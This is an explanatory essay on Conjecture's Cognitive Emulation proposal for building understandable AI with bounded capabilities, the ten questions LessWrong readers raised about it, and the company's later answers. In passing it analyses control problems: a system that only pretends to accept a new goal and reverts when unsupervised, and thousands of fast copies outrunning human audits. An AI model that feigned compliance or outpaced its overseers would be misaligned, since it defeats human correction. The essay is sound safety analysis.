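# The 2023 questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation proposal

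## What Conjecture proposed in February 2023

Cognitive Emulation (CoEm) is a plan for building artificial intelligence that reasons in human-like steps its builders can follow. A system built that way is also called "a CoEm". Conjecture, a London company that works on AI safety, announced the plan on 25 February 2023 and withheld most of the technical detail. Two weeks later, a writer named Akash and two collaborators responded with ten numbered questions on LessWrong, a web forum where researchers debate AI safety. Both the plan and the questions belong to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Many researchers in that field worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and about what happens if its makers cannot control it.

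### The company and its rules on secrecy

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, and most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, a collective that builds open-source language models. In its opening announcement, Conjecture (2022) said it chose to be a for-profit company because products and investors would let it grow quickly while its researchers kept their freedom. It also said the founders would retain complete control. Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments firm Stripe, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried.

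Some of Conjecture's early research was on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Other research treated language models as "simulators", which produce many different characters and kinds of text without having goals of their own. In *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), the company wrote that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. It said that its main interpretability result had "negligible" practical use so far, and that experienced researchers had not found the simulator idea helpful. With limited money, it decided to concentrate on one unifying agenda.

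Cognitive Emulation followed three months later and was a larger change than a narrowing of focus. In April 2022, Conjecture had expected current machine-learning methods to produce the first AGI and had set out to align such systems, but now it proposed to build a different kind of system.

Conjecture had also committed itself to a secrecy policy. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers one kind of infohazard (information whose spread could cause harm), namely anything that would help others build AGI sooner. The policy sorts projects into secret (named individuals only), private (named groups) and public. A new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities starts out secret. Before a private project becomes public, every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", has access to everything.

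The policy's strictness is based on a short calculation. If each of 30 employees keeps every secret with probability *p*, and they act independently, the chance that nothing leaks is *p* to the power of 30. That is 74% if *p* is 99%, 21% if *p* is 95%, and 4% if *p* is 90%. The policy is also broad. Its examples of presumptive infohazards include both new code that trains networks faster and the fact that Conjecture is interested in using a published technique for that purpose, since the news would draw attention to the technique. Under such a rule, even a research plan made entirely of familiar ideas could be hard to describe in public.

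### Why a forum and not a journal

LessWrong began in 2009 as a site about human reasoning. Its first writings came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher. LessWrong traces its interest in AI partly to him and partly to members who decided years ago that AI would matter enormously to humanity's future. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, a more selective site on the same database, where 50 to 100 vetted members can post without review. The Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* defends this arrangement, arguing that a young field without settled methods gains more from immediate publication and ratings by many readers than from journals.

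By 2022 a substantial portion of alignment research was being shared on the Alignment Forum, according to *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022). Speed was a large part of the appeal. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. The article also warns that a small circle of friends and colleagues can mistake agreement for truth. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes web forums as one of four places where the AI safety community produces knowledge and recruits members.

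Conjecture had named the Alignment Forum as its main outlet from the start, so when it announced a new agenda there, the comments and follow-up posts were the closest thing to peer review the agenda would get.

### The five ideas

Leahy and Alfour presented Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), subtitled "A Naive AI Safety Proposal", as a pointer to a research direction. They did not claim to have invented its parts, and named the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and the research organisation Ought among those who had proposed similar ideas.

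The proposal begins with a complaint about end-to-end systems. Developers train such a system as one large network from input to output, with no hand-designed steps in between, and make it more capable mainly by adding computing power. The network then develops internal procedures that nobody chose. Power laws relate a model's size and training to its accuracy at prediction, but researchers cannot use them to predict which abilities will appear. Users were still finding new abilities in GPT-3, and new ways to make it fail, long after OpenAI released the language model in 2020. Developers therefore cannot tell when a harmless system is about to become dangerous.

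Conjecture's alternative is to emulate the logic of human thought without emulating the brain's biology. The aim is a system that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." Conjecture accepts either neural networks or ordinary code as the underlying implementation, as long as the system's outputs and effects match what a human mind would logically do and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background.

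Because of the second condition, Conjecture wants to minimise Magic, its word for computation that works without anyone knowing how. Most modern machine learning is Magic. Leahy and Alfour accept that useful systems will need some of it, but ask developers to use as little as they can and to record where they use it and why. They model this on the programming language Rust, which by default prevents unsafe memory access. Programmers who need to bypass this protection mark the code with the keyword "unsafe", so anyone later looking for a memory fault knows where to check first.

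The analogy is helpful, but it overstates what the proposal offers. Rust's compiler rejects a program if the programmer omits a required "unsafe" mark, and Conjecture describes no equivalent for thought. A mistake inside an "unsafe" passage can also corrupt memory used by the rest of the program. The keyword shows where the risk is but doesn't contain it, and a neural network inside a CoEm could similarly mislead the other components.

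Leahy and Alfour count a lot of human intuition as Magic. One chess player objected, in a comment on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, that most good moves come from intuition. A faithful emulation of human chess might therefore have to keep the opaque part.

A CoEm differs from an uploaded brain, which the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em". An upload simulates a particular person's physical brain and is as opaque as that brain was. Trusting it therefore requires evidence that the scan and simulation are accurate and that the original person was trustworthy. Trust in a CoEm is meant to come from inspecting the finished system, which requires an explanation of how it works.

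The third idea is to use that explanation to predict and bound a system's capabilities. A system is bounded if its developers can show in advance that its capabilities will stay below a known limit. This is a stricter standard than testing a finished model and finding no dangerous ability, because testers can miss things, as they did with GPT-3. Leahy and Alfour call it a "core hope" that deeper understanding will make such bounds possible, but they do not describe how to calculate them.

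Their limit is the human regime, the range of abilities that humans have and that people designed existing laws and institutions for. They argue that societies have long experience of what people can do and how they fail, and that ordinary law would break down with an AGI because nobody could guarantee that it would stay within the limits the law takes for granted. They don't claim that humans are inherently good, or that a human mind would stay sane through 100,000 years of rewriting itself.

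From this, Leahy and Alfour derive a test for distinguishing a real CoEm from "slightly fancier unaligned AGI". Replacing the humans in any scheme with CoEms should not break the scheme or drastically change its behaviour. CoEms that replaced the staff of an accounts department, for example, would pass if the department worked as before and its checks and audits still caught what they used to catch.

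Conjecture writes that CoEms are understandable enough to keep at human level "by the definition of the paradigm". Any system that is not bounded in this way is therefore not a CoEm, but the definition does not establish whether anyone can build one.

The fifth idea is to rely on human-like retargetability. Retargetability is how easily someone can redirect a system from one task or goal to another. Humans are partly "corrigible", meaning that they accept correction and redirection. For example, speedrunners put enormous effort into lowering an arbitrary number, the time they take to finish a video game, and workers do all sorts of jobs for pay. Leahy and Alfour expect this flexibility to come fairly naturally with human-like thinking, and they expect that developers can mostly leave out emotions, values and desires.

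This last expectation conflicts with the argument about the human regime, and the proposal doesn't resolve the conflict. In a footnote, Leahy and Alfour list emotional, cultural and "self-preservational" constraints among the assumptions built into laws and institutions. A fine or a prison sentence deters people because they mind losing money and freedom. A CoEm without such feelings would be easier to redirect, but it would lack some of what makes humans manageable, so it might fail the swap test.

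### From bounded systems to an end of the danger

Conjecture wants to end the period of acute risk, when somebody could deploy an AGI that nobody knows how to control. CoEms would be tools for finding the final remedy, not the remedy itself. Leahy and Alfour say that nobody could leave CoEms unsupervised to pursue humanity's interests. Conjecture's theory of impact, its account of how its work should lead to the outcome it wants, has six steps.

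| Link in the chain | What Conjecture offers for it | Argued or asserted |
|---|---|---|
| With current methods, developers cannot foresee what a system will be able to do | The late discovery of GPT-3's abilities | Argued, with an example |
| Building from understood parts lets developers bound a system | A stated hope, and the definition of a CoEm | Mostly asserted |
| Existing safeguards can cope with a system in the human regime | Long experience with human abilities and failures | Argued |
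| Users can direct such a system to many useful tasks | The flexibility of workers, scientists and speedrunners | Argued by analogy |
| Such systems will vastly speed up alignment research | No supporting argument | Asserted |
| The research will end the acute risk before anyone deploys the first AGI | No supporting argument | Asserted |

The proposal gives less support for its later steps, which are meant to show how the world would benefit. On research, for example, humans have not solved alignment, so a system of human ability would presumably have to help by being cheap, fast or numerous, and Conjecture does not say which. Any of these would also weaken the argument from familiarity. Each system might stay within the human regime even if the group did not, and no institution has experience with ten thousand systems working without rest at many times human speed.

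The last link depends on timing, and Leahy and Alfour concede that composing simpler systems and putting human knowledge back into the design is a slower path to AGI. They compare it to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, which took a great deal of custom human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, the later DeepMind program that taught itself by playing. Since they also describe their competitors as racing, either the competitors would have to slow down or the early CoEms would have to be useful enough to make up the difference. They don't argue in the proposal that either would happen. They do recommend that the field learn all it can from existing models before building stronger ones, which would allow more time if others agreed to it.

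Leahy and Alfour acknowledge that a malicious or negligent user could still cause disaster with a CoEm. They correct their own claim that CoEms limit a system's intelligence and generality, saying instead that CoEms "allow the user to limit" them. They offer a move from a world where disaster is certain to one where careful people can avoid it. Much then depends on who the users are, and the proposal does not say how Conjecture would choose or supervise them.

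The remaining concession is the secrecy. Conjecture says it "won't share much in terms of technical details for now" because most other developers are racing towards AI that is as powerful and general as possible. That fear is reasonable if the method works, since a recipe for human-level reasoning would be valuable to the companies Conjecture wanted to slow down. But to judge the second link, readers would need to know how to build a useful system out of parts that people understand, and the secrecy kept that from them. Conjecture anticipated this kind of friction in its infohazard policy, which tells staff to say openly that they are withholding something, and to explain why, when someone asks directly.

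## The ten questions of March 2023

Some of the ten questions began as comments beneath Conjecture's proposal. Wei Dai, a long-time writer on LessWrong, objected to the claim that people have plenty of experience building safe and beneficial systems out of human-level parts. He answered that a major reason for the present danger is that "we don't know how to do this". He wrote that nobody seems able to build a corporation, or an economy, whose most powerful leaders don't race one another to advanced AI, and that even organisations founded for AI safety join the race and hand their systems to companies such as Microsoft with few or no controls. He then quoted Conjecture's reason for secrecy, that most other developers are racing, and asked how this could be true if people also have plenty of experience building safe systems.

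Other readers argued over whether he was too gloomy. One pointed out that food companies don't knowingly poison their customers and that medicine now does more good than harm, both improvements on Victorian times. Another replied that food companies add sesame, a common allergen, so that nobody can blame them for failing to keep it out.

Conjecture's footnotes contain a weaker version of the claim, that people know roughly where human thinking works "ok(ish)" and where the damage stays within acceptable limits. Wei Dai's example also counts against this version, because ordinary people in ordinary companies are running an AI race that, by Conjecture's account, could end in catastrophe. The claim is easier to defend if it covers only individuals doing familiar jobs under familiar supervision, but Conjecture claimed much more than that.

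Garrett Baker, another LessWrong member, asked for a concrete research path and said he would bet that alignment problems would show up once such a path existed. Others doubted that Conjecture had described any method. One wrote that the text "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda", and another called it a list of desiderata with the "how" missing.

Readers filled the gap with different guesses. One expected a lot of interpretability work on language models, explaining one subsystem after another until little Magic was left. A second pictured many modest neural networks whose interaction would produce general intelligence. A third took CoEms to be brain-like AI built with the help of neuroscience, although Conjecture had said it was not interested in simulating neurons.

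### How three readers made the list

Orpheus16 and NicholasKees (2023) published their list on 9 March in *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*. (The misspelling of "Conjecture" is theirs.) Orpheus16 is Akash Wasil, and NicholasKees is Nicholas Kees Dupuis, an independent AI safety researcher. They refer to "the three of us", and the third was apparently Charlotte, whose opinion they report on one point, giving only her first name.

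They each reread the proposal and wrote down questions alone, then merged their lists. The exercise took a few hours. They didn't record which questions more than one of them had thought of, so the list doesn't show how widely readers shared a doubt. They credited one question to Wei Dai and another to Baker.

The tone is friendly throughout. The questioners wrote that Conjecture's text was short and that many of their questions simply asked for the details they would need to evaluate it.

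### Five requests for details

The first question is what building blocks a CoEm would use, and which past work shows how to build powerful systems that people can understand. Conjecture had listed "understandable, discoverable and implementable" components among the properties of a finished CoEm without naming any. A good answer would name several, and at least one existing system that is both capable and understood. Such a system is hard to find. Conjecture's own example, Deep Blue, was far weaker than AlphaZero.

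Wei Dai's objection became a request for examples of what Conjecture says people know about safe systems. Igor Ivanov, commenting on the list, assumed that Conjecture meant institutions like courts, governments, corporations and universities. Besides naming institutions, Conjecture would need to explain which feature of a court or a company keeps its members in check, and why that feature would still work on a machine.

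Baker's comment became a request for one experiment that would count as part of the agenda. This is probably the most useful of the five, because a single example would have ruled out some of the readers' conflicting guesses. The experiment would need to be one that could fail. For instance, Conjecture might build a small CoEm from understood parts, predict its scores on unfamiliar tasks before running it, and then do the same for an end-to-end system of similar ability. If the predictions were no better for the CoEm, the case for building from understood parts would be in doubt.

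The three also asked how Conjecture meant to get alignment insights "purely from mining current level systems", and whether this was just interpretability under another name. The question concerned the claim that researchers can still learn a great deal from existing models. If the answer was interpretability, Conjecture needed to give readers some reason to expect faster progress than before, since only months earlier it had called the practical use of its own main result negligible. The commenter who expected interpretability work had looked closely at one published result on how transformers (the type of network behind language models) learn from examples in their input. The commenter found a clear match between theory and network only for single-layer models doing linear regression, which are very far from a working language model.

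The last request concerned the instruction to minimise Magic. The three wrote that this section "feels like that is where the juice is" but that Conjecture had barely explained it. To judge the instruction, a reader would want a way to measure how much Magic a system contains, since without one any developer could claim to have used as little as possible. The reader would also want a procedure for replacing an opaque part with an understood one, and a figure for the performance lost in doing so.

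### Forecasting what a system will become

Suppose developers fully understand a system and know everything it can do today. The first conceptual question is how they would find out what it will be able to do later, for instance after deployment or in response to a new command.

The three compare this to understanding a child's brain. A complete neuroscience might explain a two-year-old's brain well enough to describe accurately what the child can do now. It would not necessarily show what the same brain will do at thirty, because much of that depends on language, schooling and experience the child does not yet have.

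The comparison matters for Conjecture's hope of bounding a CoEm in advance, because a bound must hold in the future, and even a perfect description of the system as it is now would not guarantee that.

The strength of the comparison depends on whether a CoEm keeps learning, which Conjecture leaves open. A child's brain changes constantly, whereas developers could freeze a CoEm once it was built. Freezing helps, but it probably isn't enough. One commenter on the proposal observed that people were bad at arithmetic until someone invented positional numerals, and then became surprisingly good at it. Their brains hadn't changed, so a frozen system that can read or take notes might pick up new abilities in the same way. The commenter's broader point was that nobody knows the upper limit of human ability, which makes "human level" a vague bound.

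Charlotte regards both humans and advanced AIs as universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. On that view, such a system has every capability in principle, so it makes little sense to ask whether it has a particular one. The important question is whether it can finish the task in a reasonable time with few enough errors.

A made-up example shows why error rates matter so much. If a task has *n* steps, each step fails independently with probability *e*, and one failure ruins the task, then the chance of success is (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

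| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Someone who tested the system only on ten-step tasks would see its success rate rise from 90% to 99%, a good but hardly alarming improvement. On thousand-step tasks, the same improvement takes it from almost certain failure to success more than a third of the time. The system would seem to have suddenly gained a new ability, though it had only made fewer mistakes.

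Real AI agents are messier than this. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate for each minute a task would take a human explained agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks. In February 2026 he changed his mind, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that failure rates probably fall during a task, so agents do better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts and worse on short ones. Two curves fit the data about equally well, but one implies that the tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time are only a twentieth as long as the other implies.

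This supports Charlotte's view that error rates are hard to forecast, at least when researchers can only watch a system from outside. Her argument is much weaker for her other claim, that predicting how error rates fall with experience would be "roughly equally hard" for understandable and opaque systems. If developers know the parts of a system and how they connect, they can measure each part's errors separately and work out how those errors combine. With an end-to-end network, they may have only the overall result. This advantage shrinks, though it doesn't obviously vanish, if the parts keep learning or tend to fail together, as when a memory component and a planning component both misread the same instruction.

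The question therefore identifies a missing step from understanding to bounds but doesn't show that the step is impossible. A convincing answer would include a forecast of how a CoEm's errors will change after a given amount of new experience.

Ord's revised analysis suggests another check. The parameter for how the failure rate changes during a task is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, where 1 would mean a constant rate. If a human and an agent both succeed half the time at tasks of a given length, the human will do better than the agent on much longer tasks and worse on much shorter ones. Conjecture wants CoEms to fail in human ways, so their results should follow the human pattern.

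### Changing a goal or changing an incentive

The other conceptual question is "How easy is it to retarget humans?" The three took retargeting to mean replacing a system's goal X with a goal Y that it really pursues. A system that only pretends to have changed, and goes back to X once nobody controls it, would not count.

Humans are not very retargetable by this standard. The three granted that a much stronger party, or someone with very advanced tools of persuasion, might manage to retarget a person, and gave the example of a dictator and a citizen. Even then, they argued, the citizen often changes strategy and keeps the same goals. Retargeting a neighbour who is equally intelligent and powerful is harder still. Paying him to mow the lawn would change his incentives, and he would mow for as long as the money was worth it, but he would still want the same things from life.

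Conjecture asked only that a CoEm be flexible enough to solve many useful problems without drifting into dangerous behaviour, provided the user is careful. The speedrunners and paid workers in its examples take on new tasks without anyone rewriting their goals. The neighbour is a good counterexample to the strict reading of "retargetable" but mostly doesn't affect this looser one.

The three had anticipated the looser reading and asked why the property, read that way, would be particularly important. A decent answer is that a system must be able to switch tasks to help with many kinds of research. But this ability doesn't make the system safe, because it could still stop following instructions, as a worker who follows them for a wage can.

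Conjecture wants to leave desires out of a CoEm, which makes the human examples harder to apply. A system with no goals of its own would have no old goal to return to, which would resolve the worry about pretending. But it would also have no use for a wage, so Conjecture couldn't cite paid workers as evidence that a CoEm will do what its user asks.

A commenter with a background in neuroscience replied that the developers of a CoEm could edit its connections, wipe its memory, restore it to an earlier state and run it through thousands of test scenarios, which nobody can do to a neighbour. This is a better reply than anything in the proposal, but developers can already do all of this to end-to-end networks. They don't know which edit will have the effect they want, so the reply works only if CoEms turn out to be much easier to understand. It also assumes that the developers remain more powerful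 than the CoEm.

### A thousand copies at a thousand times the speed

That assumption seems less secure if the AI works much faster than people. In his comment on the list, Ivanov asked whether an AI of human ability is still within the human range if it writes long texts in seconds and never stops working. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation*, a LessWrong post from April 2023, gives an example of why speed could matter even if every system thinks exactly like a person. Authoritarian governments survive partly because protesters need time to find one another and coordinate, and the police can break up a protest while it is small. If CoEms could coordinate much faster, such governments might become far less stable. That might be good, but it shows how an institution can depend on human slowness without anyone having planned it.

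In the comments on Conjecture's proposal, another reader argued that running one human-level system at human speed achieves about as much as hiring someone, but running a thousand of them at a thousand times normal speed amounts to running a completely different AI system, with its own dangers.

Each copy does a thousand years' work in a year, so a thousand copies do a million person-years. During a human auditor's eight-hour shift, they would do eight million hours of work, or about 4,000 working years. No audit designed for human staff could keep up, so the swap would fail Conjecture's own test of replacing people with CoEms.

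Conjecture could respond by limiting how many copies run and how fast. The same reader had heard from someone at the company that the idea was a system "safe to run at a human speed", which suggests that at least one employee had such a limit in mind. The limit would help defend the claim about familiar institutions but weaken the claim that CoEms will vastly speed up alignment research.

There are options between the extremes. A thousand copies at ordinary speed would resemble a large research institute, which societies know how to run, and might be well worth having. The dilemma therefore does not rule out the proposal, but Conjecture would have to specify the speed and number of copies at which its safety argument still holds, which the proposal does not do.

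Any limit on a CoEm's intelligence would also have to hold when users try to change it. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, another LessWrong post from April 2023, quotes Leahy as saying in an interview that he expected it would be straightforward to make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent by "changing variables", and that the safety story would then fail.

### Competitors, staff and architecture

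The three remaining questions are more practical. One is whether CoEms could compete with systems that rely on Magic, or whether the plan works only with ambitious global coordination, such as governments forbidding the use of Magic in training. This bears on Conjecture's hope of ending the acute risk before anyone deploys the first AGI.

Commenters on the proposal were mostly doubtful. One thought that a CoEm would be harder to build than any other AGI, because it resembled the hand-designed AI that had disappointed people before deep learning. Another said that Conjecture should have started seven years earlier. Someone replied with the example of the human genome, which took ten years to sequence the first time. A rival project started nearly seven years in, used a different technology and finished at about the same time. The example shows that a project can start late and still catch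 up, but the rival had found a faster method, whereas Conjecture described its own as slower.

The commenter with the neuroscience background expected the project to take 10 to 15 years and mainstream machine learning to become catastrophically dangerous within about five. The commenter liked the approach but was frustrated that Conjecture had not mentioned the need for someone to buy time. To answer this well, Conjecture would have had to explain either how CoEms could keep up or who would slow everyone else down. One reader did think the idea could become a law barring AIs from doing anything an employer couldn't pay a person to do.

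The staffing question was how many technical researchers Conjecture had and what share of its alignment work would go to CoEms. Conjecture called CoEms its "new primary safety proposal", and the answers would have helped readers judge what "primary" meant and whether the plan was feasible. The same commenter guessed that finishing in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that Conjecture had "a handful" of people and perhaps a few million dollars.

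The list ends with cognitive architectures, designs that divide thinking among separate components, such as memory and planning, with specified links between them. The three asked how far CoEms would rely on them and, if they did, why the result should be human-like. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* sketches one possible design. A language model deliberately not trained on code would act as coordinator. When it needed software, it would write a specification in plain English, and a person or a specialised model would build the program. People could then inspect what passed between the coordinator and the builder.

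That would make the system easier to check, but it wouldn't make it think like a person. A commenter on the proposal made a similar point about Conjecture's design and a multi-component design that the researcher Eric Drexler had recently proposed. Splitting a system into parts does not guarantee that it is interpretable, robust or easy to redirect, so the designer has to demonstrate each property for a particular architecture. Evidence of human-likeness might be that the system makes the same mistakes as people on the same problems.

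Orpheus16 and NicholasKees ended by acknowledging that satisfactory answers to some questions might reveal infohazards, but hoped that Conjecture could answer others safely. The questions divide fairly well into these two groups. Naming the building blocks, or a technique for removing Magic, could plausibly have helped a competitor, and Conjecture's infohazard policy would probably have covered both. It is much harder to see how a competitor would have benefited from learning the number of researchers, an example of a safe institution, what "retargetability" meant, or whether the plan depended on governments. In the comments, Leahy called the list "great questions" and promised a follow-up post.

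## What Conjecture answered, 2023 to 2026

Leahy wrote beneath the list that Conjecture was collecting questions from the community and planned to address them in a post "in the next couple of weeks". Later Mikhail Samin, another LessWrong member, asked him, "Are you still planning to address the questions?" In August 2026 the page for the post by Orpheus16 and NicholasKees showed no reply to Samin. Leahy kept writing for LessWrong about interpretability, pauses in AI development and his company's software, but none of those posts was the promised follow-up, and no such post has turned up elsewhere.

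Conjecture explained more of its plan elsewhere, without referring to the list. Some of these explanations only restated the February claims, but others added information that helps a reader check or narrow a claim, and only those count as answers here.

### What Leahy would do with a CoEm

The earliest explanation came on 13 April 2023 in *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation*, a podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. Leahy named doing science and running a company as possible uses for a CoEm. He was aiming for conditional safety, meaning that the system shouldn't kill a responsible user who follows the exact protocol for using it. He also said that someone could make a CoEm superhuman and unsafe by "changing variables".

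If a user can lift the bound by changing a setting, safety depends on who has access to the settings. Leahy accepted this. He assumed Conjecture could keep the system from being stolen, and talked of fusing with one or more national governments and working with their military and intelligence services to keep it secure. He would then use the CoEm to produce enormous economic value and tell people they could have whatever they wanted, but "in return, don't build AGI."

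This explained more than the February proposal had about how useful CoEms would end the danger, but the plan is still weak. A company could take the goods and break its promise in secret, so the trade would need inspectors, and safety would then depend mostly on them. A company that expected AGI to be worth more than anything Conjecture could sell would have no reason to trade. And to make that much money, Conjecture would probably have to run a great many CoEms or run them very fast, which raises the problem of the thousand copies again.

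On 24 April, a reader who had watched the interview asked on LessWrong whether CoEm was a safer form of AI or "just another horse entering the race". The reader thought that the market pressures driving the race would affect Conjecture too, and that it was casting itself as the good guys with the good AI, much as OpenAI had. The reader also argued that outsiders would have to trust that a locked-away CoEm was safe, because to them it would look like any other black box, and that other developers would try to copy a new architecture once they learned it worked, perhaps without the precautions.

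Conjecture could hardly dismiss the last point, since it kept its own work secret out of the same fear. The point about trust is less convincing. Conjecture could let government inspectors look inside a CoEm, and if the design were understandable, they would learn far more than they could from an end-to-end network. But Leahy's stated reason for involving governments was security rather than inspection.

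### The parts of a CoEm

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a short page on the company's website dated July, gave a first description of the components. A CoEm would consist of language models trained for specific tasks, ordinary software and a library of "macros", small routines that each automate a piece of human work. Developers would use the language models sparingly. A person would stay in the loop, and users could read the steps the system follows and edit them when it goes wrong.

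Conjecture also said it would avoid scaling models up without limit, autonomous agents or swarms of them, big black boxes, and training a network end to end to choose actions. A network trained that way would get its goals from a process nobody understands. Ruling out swarms partly answers the worry about a thousand copies, but it doesn't limit speed, and a library of fast macros could also run too quickly for a human auditor to follow.

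Other statements on the page repeat claims that readers had asked Conjecture to demonstrate. Conjecture writes that "for any human-level task" its system can reliably build a module that solves it, and that developers will have guarantees about what a CoEm will do and why. The page contains no example of such a module and no method for deriving a guarantee.

A researcher who interned at Conjecture that summer later published his own account of its strategy, after staff had commented on a draft. He wrote that a system becomes more bounded whenever its developers move reasoning out of the language model into small steps that people can check, or replace the model with a smaller one. This is practical advice for reducing Magic, but it also changes the meaning of "bounded" from a limit known in advance to a matter of degree. On his reading, a system could keep becoming more bounded without anyone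 being able to name a thing it can't do. He wrote that the short-term goal was only to demonstrate that boundedness was doable.

### Five phases, with CoEm last

Conjecture's fullest statement is *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2 December 2024). Leahy and Alfour want developers to treat AI as a software problem. They use "cognitive software" to mean, roughly, instructions that you could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern but cannot yet turn into ordinary code. They compare current AI development to work on Oracle's database. According to one former employee, nobody understands its millions of lines of code, and engineers must run millions of tests after changing a single line. Leahy and Alfour argue that neural networks are worse, because Oracle's engineers can at least test one part of the code in isolation.

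The roadmap has five phases, though Leahy and Alfour expected work on them to overlap. Phase 1 is infrastructure. Conjecture had built a platform called Tactics that handles databases, log-ins and connections to language models, so a developer can put an AI program online with as little as one line of code. Phase 2 is a programming language, CTAC, about halfway between ordinary code and written prompts. It was inspired by Ltac, a language inside the proof-checking program Coq. Ltac's "try" command restores the earlier state of a proof if a step fails, and Conjecture wanted similar commands for AI. One would make the system review its recent steps and write comments on them. Another would turn a record of those steps into a reusable program.

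Together, the two phases clear up much of what readers had been guessing at in 2023, though neither makes a system safe by itself. Ordinary code controls which steps run and in what order, and calls a neural network for the parts that code can't handle.

Phase 3, "horizontal scaling", means covering more tasks of similar difficulty. It is modeled on Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing small programs, called skills, and reusing old skills inside new ones. Voyager stores what it learns in code that a person can read, and GPT-4 itself stays the same. Leahy and Alfour propose that people review such code before it runs, monitor it while it runs and study the record afterwards.

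Leahy and Alfour point out that in one run Voyager wrote some sensible skills, such as "craftChest", and then less sensible ones, such as "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Anyone can read one of these files, but a library of thousands that overlap and call one another might be as hard to understand as Oracle's database. They call preventing this the key problem of the phase.

Voyager also illustrates the questioners' worry about forecasting. Its abilities grew although nobody retrained GPT-4, much as people got better at arithmetic by adopting positional numerals. A readable library helps developers see what the system has learned so far, but not predict what it will learn next.

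Phase 4, "vertical scaling", covers harder tasks that require developers to change the neural network itself. Leahy and Alfour want a procedure for "deliberate teaching", in which developers add a piece of knowledge, check whether and how the model absorbed it, and undo the change if it generalised in an unintended way. Ideally, developers would start with an "Empty Language Model", trained on patterns but not on facts, and add the facts one by one. Leahy and Alfour write that nobody can know everything already in an ordinary pretrained model and that "reverse engineering seems hopeless". This fits Leahy's argument in a March 2023 talk at MIT that research into the inner mechanisms of networks would by default probably do more harm than good.

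Conjecture could not afford to build an Empty Language Model, so its researchers worked on training existing models further. They wanted to teach a model a set of facts or instructions, predict how it would generalise from them, and make sure it learned nothing unwanted, such as human psychology from the comments programmers leave in their code. This is the sort of concrete experiment Baker had asked for, and it can fail if the prediction is wrong. Leahy and Alfour reported "significant progress" and thought they knew how to reach the goal, but gave no results.

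Phase 5 is Cognitive Emulation. Its programs would follow human ways of reasoning, and one milestone would be to collect the proof techniques that mathematicians mostly pass on by word of mouth and turn them into reusable software. Leahy and Alfour wrote that they had already done a fair amount of work on this phase, but that what human cognition is and how to achieve it "will have to wait for another day." Almost 21 months after the list, Conjecture had described most of the supporting technology for a CoEm but still held back how it would emulate human thought.

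### Leahy's replies beneath the roadmap

Leahy said more in the comments, including that he was most confident in the first three phases. On Magic, he explained that no existing theory predicts which problems need a neural network and which can be solved with ordinary code. He doesn't expect such a theory any sooner than a solution to P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Until then, he said, developers should use as much code as they can and keep the neural components tightly bounded. Developers can use this rule of thumb, but it doesn't let them measure how much Magic remains, and the language model at the centre of the system is still Magic.

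One commenter pressed Leahy on the traditional hard problems of alignment, such as whether a system's goals will stay the same as it becomes more capable. Leahy hoped that CoEm would make these problems irrelevant, because developers who can't ensure that a system will behave can choose to build one they understand instead. He suspected that people talk about agents and goals because they lack deeper knowledge. He argued that someone who could construct a living creature from its cells would not need psychology to predict its behavior.

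The commenter answered that a high-level theory can be wrong because it leaves out detail, like Newton's physics, or because it is confused from the start, like the medieval theory of the four humours. Newton's physics still works, and it helped people find the better theory. Leahy was treating goals like the humours, and the commenter thought they were more like Newton's physics. The commenter seems to be right. An engineer who had read every line of Deep Blue's code would still find it useful to assume that the machine was trying to win when guessing its next move. If that holds for CoEms, questions about their goals remain even when their parts are understood, and the question about retargeting still needs an answer.

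They also disagreed about what happens when developers can gain capability by making a system harder to understand. Leahy replied that anyone who did this would no longer be following the paradigm, though he admitted this was only trivially true. He said that whether people make that trade is "a governance problem, not a technical problem". The commenter thought this a bad place to rely on governance, because the line between understandable and opaque systems is blurry and the rewards for crossing it are huge.

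Money was another obstacle. Leahy said he couldn't afford the computers for a pretraining project or the salaries of a new research team. The commenter wondered why the work needed to be so large and suggested a PhD student with two graphics processors might make progress on it.

### How the ten questions fared

| Question | Status | Source and date | What readers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks, and past systems that people can understand | Partly answered | Conjecture, July 2023; Leahy and Alfour, December 2024 | Readable programs that call language models; Voyager comes closest, but relies on GPT-4 |
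| Examples of safe and beneficial systems at human level | Partly answered | Leahy and Alfour, December 2024 | Aviation and nuclear power |
| An experiment within the agenda | Answered | Leahy and Alfour, December 2024 | Teach a model chosen facts and predict how it generalises |
| Insights from existing systems | Partly answered | Leahy and Alfour, December 2024 | Some in-house tools for examining networks, but little hope of full reverse engineering |
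| How to minimise Magic | Partly answered | Leahy and Alfour, December 2024, and Leahy's comments | Use code wherever possible; no measure of what remains |
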